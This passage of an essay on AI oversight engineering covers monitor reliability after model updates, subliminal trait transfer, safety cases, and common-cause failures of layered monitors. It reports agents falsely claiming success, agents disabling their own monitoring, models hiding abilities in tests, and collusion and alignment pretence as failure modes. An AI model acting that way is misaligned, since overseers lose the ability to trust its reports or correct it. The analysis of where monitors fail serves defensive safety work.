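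Only the top row matches Littlewood and Rushby's argument, in which a sound safeguard misses nothing. After the update, removing all doubt about the monitor's loyalty would prevent about one miss a day, while restoring its recall would prevent 15. However, the count understates the value of trust, because a disloyal monitor might let through the most damaging actions.

No trained model supports a claim of perfection. A monitor with 95% recall on a test has missed 5% of the harmful cases, and Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in final testing destroys a claim of perfection and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Zhao and colleagues show that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests need not raise confidence in perfection, because a system with very rare failures would produce the same record. Evidence of perfection therefore has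 to come mainly from analysing a simple design. A neural network with billions of weights is not simple, and nobody has a complete specification of "harmful" to check it against.

A completely honest monitor can also become less accurate when the overseen system changes. *CURA* (2026) compared two AI agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent completed 113 and reported failure 142 times. The stronger one completed 290 and never reported failure, although it wrongly claimed success 64 times. If an operator replaced the weaker agent with the stronger one, a monitor that flags only the tasks an agent reports as failed would go from 142 alarms to none and miss all 71 tasks the stronger agent failed.

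*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a more general account. A monitor that reads a system's reasoning needs some idea of what the system will do after such reasoning. The paper calls the difference between this expectation and the system's real behaviour the "information gap". A larger gap makes the monitor more likely to misread the reasoning. Using the system to monitor itself would remove the gap, but that monitor would be no more trustworthy than the system. A developer can also reduce the gap by training the monitor on examples of the system's reasoning and outputs, but it is then unclear whether trust in the monitor is still justified.

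### What the trust rests on

Most evidence that a model can be trusted concerns what it is able to do. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* proposes testing whether a model can think strategically and understand its own situation well enough to sustain a deception. If it can't, it is very unlikely to deceive its overseers successfully, whatever its dispositions.

This evidence concerns the monitor, so retraining the monitor can invalidate it, but updating the overseen system doesn't. In *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, UK AISI expects that as models become more capable, it will become less clear whether they deserve trust. Giving the monitor new tools or a memory could also give it abilities it lacked during testing, even if its weights stay the same.

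An operator therefore has to choose which evidence to renew after an update to the monitored system. If the monitor stays the same, the evidence for trusting it still applies, but its recall may have fallen. If the operator retrains the monitor to restore its recall, someone has to test its trustworthiness again.

Trust based on a model's good behaviour in tests is harder to carry over, because the tests show what the model does on the inputs tested. Retraining can also change behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made language models misbehave broadly.

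Developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or train both on similar data. If the small model is then used as a monitor, it may share the larger model's errors, as AI judges often do. If the shared training also produced a harmful disposition, both models could have it, and tests that missed it in one might miss it in the other. A monitor too weak to deceive anyone would still be safe in this respect, but one trusted for its good behaviour might not be.

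### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

Training a monitor on the overseen system's outputs could also pass on the system's traits, even if the outputs look harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As Nief and colleagues describe the method, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it sometimes became much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

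In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student had the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each weight affects each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and δ is

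δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the input is about. With different starting weights, the student's J would be different, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

When the trait comes from a prompt, the teacher's weights don't change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in this case the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while generating the training data, the trait did not pass to the student.

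Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, and the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. This dependence offers little reassurance about monitors, because an operator would normally train and run a monitor with the same instructions.

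Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect under much broader conditions, including when they trained all the weights. They fine-tuned small student models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase, in percentage points, for those students.

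| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These shares are all far higher than chance would produce, so a monitor with a different ancestry is safer but not immune. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

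Different ancestry had a less clear advantage when the student wrote the text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, across sizes and families. A developer who uses this method to build a monitor from the overseen system can't rely on different ancestry to keep the system's traits out of the monitor.

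Screening the training data may not prevent the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In one model family, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. Testing the student afterwards can also miss a transferred trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's rather than the same trait. Repeated training doesn't necessarily remove a trait either. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), where each model learned from the previous one's outputs, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

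These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and they don't show that a monitor would learn to ignore harmful actions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that talks more about owls may have learned to prefer them or only to mention them more often. The students also learned to imitate the teacher, whereas a monitor could learn only to predict people's verdicts on the overseen system's outputs, which these experiments did not test. Until someone runs that test, a developer can use the outputs to test the monitor or adjust its threshold, because neither changes the monitor's weights.

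### Fixed checks and model-based monitors

A short program with a precise rule can do some monitoring tasks without a trained model. Such a program can be simple enough that someone could plausibly claim it is perfect, and it returns the same result for the same action whichever model produced it.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows how well such a check can work. In its tests, an AI assistant serves several customers, and a monitor has to tell from one conversation whether the assistant has given a user someone else's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value is obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared each value with a list of valid ones was right every time, while nine language models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%. In a similar test, telling the models what to look for raised their average from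 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of their difficulty came from not having an explicit rule.

The program works only because someone knew which values were valid and what a leak would look like. If the leaked value is another customer's ordinary address, a monitor that reads only that conversation can do no better than guess. Xu therefore had model-based monitors compare the response with a second run of the same request, in which the other customers' data were different. When the monitors compared only the requested item, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared the whole response, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless responses, because a language model words its answers differently each time.

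How much a fixed check helps after an update depends on which actions it covers. Suppose the developer in the million-action example adds a check that catches every harmful action of one kind. Daily misses fall from 20 to 4 if the check covers the 20 harmful actions a day that the monitor is bad at catching after the update, but only to 19 if it covers 20 of the other harmful actions.

How long a check remains useful depends on the property it checks. A rule that blocks an agent's "delete" command would stop protecting a database if the agent gained a tool that could empty it some other way. A rule in the database itself, which rejects any deletion without a person's approval, would cover both routes and any added later. This follows Littlewood and Rushby's advice to take the property from the safety requirement instead of from the details of one component. The database rule also needs its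 own tests for false alarms, since blocking a legitimate deletion can cause harm.

No such rule exists for many harms. A program can check whether a person approved a deletion, but it can't judge whether a research summary is misleading or whether a code change hides a weakness. A model-based monitor can try to judge these things, but it needs new tests after each update. If a developer can't predict which kinds of harm an update will make more common, they could reserve fixed checks for the few actions that would do the most damage, where a lasting guarantee is most valuable.

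## Safety cases when one cause can defeat several safeguards

A developer that relies on several safeguards can use a safety case to argue that the system as a whole is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for advanced AI.

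Many safety cases depend on one safeguard catching the problem when another fails. A single change to the monitored system can weaken all the safeguards at once, and a safety case can easily leave this out.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of something that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim.

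A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone. Its safety case includes the claim that the battery has enough charge for the flight, and a defeater is that the battery monitor may be out of calibration.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with two layers of protection, an activation probe and a language model that reads the agent's chain of thought.

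| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The two monitors together miss less than 0.5% of the agent's harmful actions |
| Smaller claims | The probe misses at most 5%, and the reasoning monitor misses at most 5% |
| Evidence | Separate tests of each monitor on harmful actions by the agent |
| Argument | An action goes unnoticed only if both monitors miss it, and 5% × 5% = 0.25% |
| Defeater | The testers may have used only obvious sabotage |

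The safety case relies twice on the agent staying the same, although this assumption is not in the table. The evidence comes from the version of the agent that the company tested, but the claims are about the version the company is running now. Multiplying the two monitors' miss rates also assumes that their misses are independent, and this must hold for the current version too.

One round of fine-tuning could undermine every step by rotating the direction the probe reads, changing what the agent writes in its reasoning, and shifting the agent's harmful actions towards a kind that both monitors tend to miss. A reviewer might list these as three separate defeaters and judge it unlikely that all three are true, although they have the same cause.

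The company may not even know about the change if its agent runs on another company's model, which Lee and colleagues describe as common.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Besides monitoring models, developers train them to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

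The comparison covers seven techniques, three of which train a model on feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets it from people, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization from a less capable supervisor. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a stronger AI learns from the result. Representation engineering finds and alters the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

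Dung and Mai then rate each technique against seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. The table shows counts of their ratings.

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | 4 | 0 |
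| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

The overlap is greatest among the techniques that are easiest to use. RLHF has five failure modes, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share all of them. By these ratings, adding AI feedback to human feedback would not cover any of the conditions under which human feedback can fail. Debate and representation engineering share only the last failure mode in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

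A jump in capability is the clearest case of a change in the overseen system. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that RLAIF works when the AI giving feedback is much weaker than the one in training, so a sudden advance between generations could make the feedback unreliable. Weak-to-strong generalization has the same weakness if each generation is supposed to supervise the next. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the system, because narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. The same four techniques, debate and the three that use feedback, are vulnerable to both changes.

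Dangerous generalization can appear when only the inputs change, because a model that behaves well in situations like those in its training might behave badly in others. Collusion and early pretence are different because a system could have those problems from the start.

These ratings rest on the researchers' reading of the literature, not on experiments, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table also disagree in places. In the table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Changing those two ratings would raise its number of failure modes from two to four, and it would no longer look like one of the most robust techniques.

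Two techniques that share a failure mode could both fail under the same condition, but this doesn't show how often they would. Dung and Mai left monitoring and safety testing out of their comparison. A developer can use their table to identify common causes to investigate, but not to estimate a failure rate.

### Defeaters that depend on each other

Someone who reviews a safety case may find dozens of defeaters and has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a score that rises with the probability that a defeater is true and with its effect on confidence in the top claim, and falls with the effort needed to investigate it. The score treats defeaters as independent. The researchers describe four ways in which they might not be:

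- One defeater may make another more likely.
- The same test may provide evidence about both.
- Fixing one problem may make the other irrelevant.
- Several defeaters may need to be assessed as a group.

They leave a method for handling these cases to future work.

The first three apply directly to the two monitors. Suppose the probe and the reasoning monitor each have a 10% chance of being stale. If these chances are independent, the chance that both are stale is 1%. If the same updates cause both problems, it could be as high as 10%. But one set of tests on the updated agent would settle both doubts, and going back to the previous version of the agent would remove both. A reviewer who scored the defeaters separately would underestimate both the danger and the value of investigating it.

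How much the independence assumption matters depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and Fox's team examine a claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within another. Counting the supporting assumptions, this small part of a safety case has seven components, and the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the claim.

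The researchers note that the three steps are not fully independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all of them. This hardly weakens the calculation. If a claim requires seven components to hold, and confidence in each is 99.3%, then confidence in the claim is 95.2%, assuming the components are independent. It cannot fall below 95.1% under any kind of dependence, and it would be higher than 95.2% if the doubts were positively correlated.

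A safety case often contains both steps that must all succeed and backup safeguards of which only one has to work. Assuming that failures are independent is nearly harmless for the steps but can badly understate the risk for the backups. If two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, independence implies that both miss 0.25% of them, but the true rate could be as high as 5%, which is 20 times as high.

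### What happened to an inherited safety case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested what happens when one company tries to reuse another's safety case. Google DeepMind had published a case that its Gemini 2.5 model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its operators don't share. The researchers played the staff of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products.

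The original safety case did not transfer to RobotCorp, even though the model was the same. Google DeepMind's case covered only use inside Google, where it could assume good oversight. RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. The researchers took "severe harm" in the original case to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million or a single death. The original case also had unresolved defeaters.

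One of its assumptions was that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI. RobotCorp's team dropped this assumption and designed new controls that do not require a reviewer to outsmart the agent. All of the agent's code must pass several automated checks, which run where the agent can't alter them. Another check examines the agent's changes together, in case the agent has spread something harmful across several of them. The table shows how this affected the ten defeaters about oversight.

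| Outcome | Defeaters |
|---|---|
| Cancelled by the new argument | The agent may code better than its reviewers, write more than they can read, split an exploit across several changes, or sway reviewers with its descriptions |
| Deferred to separate claims | Harm may occur before the response, the agent may become more capable, and harmful code may already be in products |
| Partly cancelled | The approved requirements may themselves be wrong |
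| Passed to the robot's physical controls | A missed defect in the code may injure someone |
| Left to another part of the case | The agent may hide its abilities during tests |

The treatment of growing capability is the most relevant to changing systems. RobotCorp's top claim covers three months, during which the supplier might release a new model. The team therefore limited its oversight claim to one model version, one set of surrounding software and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new configuration passes the tests.

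The new argument also has a weakness, which the team recorded as an open defeater of high severity. The argument holds only if no two of its main elements share a failure mode. RobotCorp assumes that its automated checks are diverse because they were chosen for diversity. If they all miss the same problems, they catch no more together than one of them would alone. This could easily happen if the agent helped to write the checking tools, so the team decided not to count such tools towards the diversity requirement.

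The evidence taken from Google DeepMind has a similar problem. The claims that the model lacked stealth and that it lacked situational awareness rest on the same testing method, so a flaw in that method would undermine both.

RobotCorp's team planned to measure whether its tools miss the same things, but had not yet gathered this or any other evidence for the new controls. In a wider list of 18 defeaters for the whole case, only the old assumption about oversight counts as replaced. Cancelling four defeaters had therefore made the case depend largely on an untested claim of independence. In response, the team changed the decision RobotCorp would make from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

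### The beta-factor model

When engineers can't assume that safeguards fail independently, they commonly use the beta-factor model to estimate how often the safeguards fail together. In this model, a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) uses the model to assess industrial safety systems under the international standard IEC 61508.

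Take two similar layers that each fail with probability q. The common cause has probability βq, and each layer fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)q. Both fail if the common cause occurs or if both have separate failures at once:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]².

If each layer fails 5% of the time and β is 0.1, both layers fail together at a rate of 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.7%. If the layers were independent, the rate would be 0.25%. The company in the earlier example claimed a joint miss rate below 0.5%, so its claim would be false even before the agent changed.

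An update can raise both the failure rate and β.

| Each layer's failure rate | β | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 11% | 4% |

In the last row, the joint rate is 44 times the 0.25% in the company's safety case. If the system took 100 harmful actions a day, the company would miss 11 a day instead of the one every four days it expected. Retesting each monitor separately would reveal the rise to 20% but not the rise in β, so the company would still underestimate the joint rate by almost two thirds.

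### Where beta comes from

Established industries base β on experience. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), which assesses the digital controls of nuclear plants, describes estimating it from existing failure data. When there is too little data, assessors can use a scoring system. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) adapts one for nuclear software. Assessors grade eight factors from A to E, add up the points for each grade and divide the total by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001 with the best grade on every factor to 0.3 with the worst. Brissaud and Oliveira assume values between 0.02 and 0.10 for their example.

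Nobody appears to have estimated β for AI monitors from operating records. When several monitors miss the same problem, it usually goes unreported, and monitors and the systems they oversee change so often that a record might be out of date before it was long enough to use.

The nearest substitute is a measured correlation between the failures of different AI safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The defences, which included text filters, a safety classifier and two probes, all protected the same model. The correlations between their failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs that the researchers could measure.

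For two layers that each fail 5% of the time, those correlations would produce the same joint failure rates as β values of about 0.31 and 0.76. Even 0.31 is slightly above the worst score in the nuclear system. However, the attacker in the test adapted to the defences, so the values for an agent's ordinary mistakes could be much lower.

Nearly all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared only attacks of similar difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also concerns jailbreak defences around one model, likewise attributes most of the association to how hard each harmful behaviour is to elicit, but does not settle whether the shared model contributes to the rest. If difficulty is the main cause, β depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, so a value measured on one mix would be wrong for another. The joint failure rate of independently written programs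 depends on the mix in the same way.

A developer who has no value for β can still use a ceiling. Two layers can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone:

P(both fail) ≤ min(P(A fails), P(B fails)).

If one monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the other misses 20%, together they miss at most 5%, however their misses are related. Without an assumption about that relationship, the second monitor can't lower this ceiling. The ceiling also depends on up-to-date miss rates. If an update raised the better monitor's miss rate from 5% to 20%, the ceiling based on the old tests would no longer hold.

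### A common cause in the fault tree

Fault tree analysis shows where safeguards in a safety case share a common cause of failure. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that analysts start with a hazard and work down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means that every event below it must happen, and an "or" gate means that any one is enough.

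For the company's coding agent, the hazard at the top is a harmful action that nobody notices. Below it is an "and" gate, because the probe and the reasoning monitor must both miss the action. Under each monitor is an "or" gate, because either a failure of that monitor alone or a common cause can make it miss the action. The same common cause appears under both monitors, so it can produce the hazard by itself. Engineers call this a single point of failure and try to remove it from the design.

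The tree accounts only for the common causes that someone includes in it. An update to the agent is the obvious one, because the same weights produce both the activations and the reasoning. McDermid and colleagues add shared training data and a shared base model. Prompts that contain hidden instructions could also mislead several monitors at once. The agent's own actions can also impair the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

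Giving monitors different evidence may remove some common causes of failure. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), a study of twelve small models that approve payments, finds that published designs rarely do this. A probe and a reasoning monitor read different evidence, but both depend on what the agent computes or writes. A log from the company's database would be more independent because it records what the agent did.

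The calculation also has to keep the system's different states apart. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time in an updated form that nobody has retested. Both monitors miss 11% of harmful actions in that state and 0.7% otherwise. The overall joint miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 11% ≈ 1.7%,

and nearly two thirds of it comes from the untested 10%. An analyst who averaged first would find that each monitor misses 6.5% of harmful actions, square that figure and get 0.4%. Brissaud and Oliveira warn about the same mistake in industrial fault trees, where analysts should calculate the top event's probability at each moment and only then take the average.

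If the update is a coupled fault, it also makes the agent behave worse. If harmful actions doubled from 100 to 200 a day in the updated state, the two monitors would miss 22 a day instead of 0.7. A fault tree that starts with a harmful action and considers only the monitors would leave out half of this increase, so the estimate of how often harmful actions occur must also account for the update.

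### A revised argument

With these pieces, the company can rewrite its safety case so that the stability assumption is a claim that someone can check.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Stability claim | The agent in use has the same weights, tools, permissions and settings as the tested one, and it receives similar inputs |
| Events that void the claim | A change to any of these, an unexplained shift in alarms, or 90 days without a test |
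| Joint failure | Both monitors missed 7 of the same 1,000 harmful actions by this version |
| Common-cause branch | An estimate for changes that happen without anyone noticing |
| Fallback | The agent may propose changes but not merge them until the monitors pass new tests |

The list of voiding events should include changes to the monitors as well as to the agent. As in a change control plan, the company could specify a full test after fine-tuning, which often harmed probes, and a short one after storing a model's weights in fewer bits, which rarely did.

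A time limit is necessary because some changes produce no warning. Brissaud and Oliveira distinguish between faults that automatic checks reveal at once, faults that only a periodic test reveals, and faults that appear only in a real emergency. A stale monitor is usually the second kind. If monitors are equally likely to become stale at any time between tests, a stale monitor stays in use for half the interval on average, or 45 days with a 90-day limit. Tests may also miss some faults. In their example, Brissaud and Oliveira assume that a periodic test can find 70% to 90% of the faults that automatic checks miss.

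The company can replace the multiplication in the original argument with the measured rate of joint misses. It needs no value for β because it counts these misses directly. Seven joint misses in 1,000 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 1.4% for the true rate. The company could therefore claim that its monitors together miss less than 1.5% of harmful actions like those in the test, but not that they miss less than 0.5%. Supporting the stricter claim would require about 600 cases with no joint misses.

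The fallback has to work without the monitors, because during retesting nobody knows how often either one fails, and the company can't calculate even the ceiling. RobotCorp's rule works because the software that controls merging blocks the agent regardless of what the agent or the monitors do. Such a simple rule is also closer to the possibly perfect safeguard at Sizewell B than any trained model could be. The company could instead keep running the previous version, whose tests are still valid, if its supplier still offers it.

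Under this protection, if the agent changes once a month and retesting takes three days, the company loses the agent's full use about 10% of the time. Dung and Mai's failure mode about the cost of safety applies here, since a company under commercial pressure might shorten the tests or decide that a change was too small to count. Either would be harder to do quietly if the list of voiding events were written in advance and the merging software enforced it.

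### Are the numbers only guesses?

Many numbers in safety cases are little better than guesses. RobotCorp's team set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, but did not derive the figure or assess how confident to be that the company could meet it. For their cyberattack example, Barrett and Fox's team had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each defeater was to be true. One estimate was a 71% chance that cyber risks would grow faster than the developer could monitor them. Repeating the procedure ten times typically changed the estimates by only 4 to 7 percentage points, but this does not show that they are accurate, because the same models could make the same mistake every time.

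Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created the method both teams use, recommend probabilities of this kind mainly for less critical systems, and only after reviewers have checked that the argument is logically sound.

A rough estimate of β can be useful if the decision does not depend on its exact value. The company's original claim, a joint miss rate below 0.5%, is false for any β above about 0.055. Brissaud and Oliveira assume values both above and below this for industrial equipment, and the jailbreak tests imply values above 0.3. The company doesn't know its own β, but it has good reason not to rely on a figure below 0.055. It can test the monitors on the same cases instead of arguing about the number.

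This reply works for failures that are common enough to count, but not for a claim such as RobotCorp's one in 10,000, which covers the robots' whole lifetime and includes harms that no test can sample. The number in such a claim mainly reflects how much risk the company intends to accept.

### Do safety cases create false confidence?

A well-written argument can persuade people that a system is safe when it is not. Gohar and colleagues report that faulty safety cases have contributed to several aviation incidents, and cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar criticism from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate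 on collecting evidence.

Developers have a motive to conclude that their own systems are safe, so Barrett and Fox's team recommend explicitly assigning other people, including some outside the company, to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said they found it partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

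Feakins and colleagues agree with much of Greenblatt's criticism but blame the way AI developers have used safety cases. Most published examples address only whether a finished model is safe to release. In established industries, engineers gather evidence about risks from the start of development until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of many design decisions, not just because it passed its final tests.

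This answers the objection only for companies that work this way. A developer could write an excellent stability claim and then ignore the events that void it. The RobotCorp exercise gives some reason for optimism, since looking for defeaters led the team to narrow the agent's use, add controls and postpone the decision to deploy it. But the team had no product to sell and no customer deadline. A better test would be whether a company that has already deployed an agent revokes the agent's permissions when a retest is overdue.
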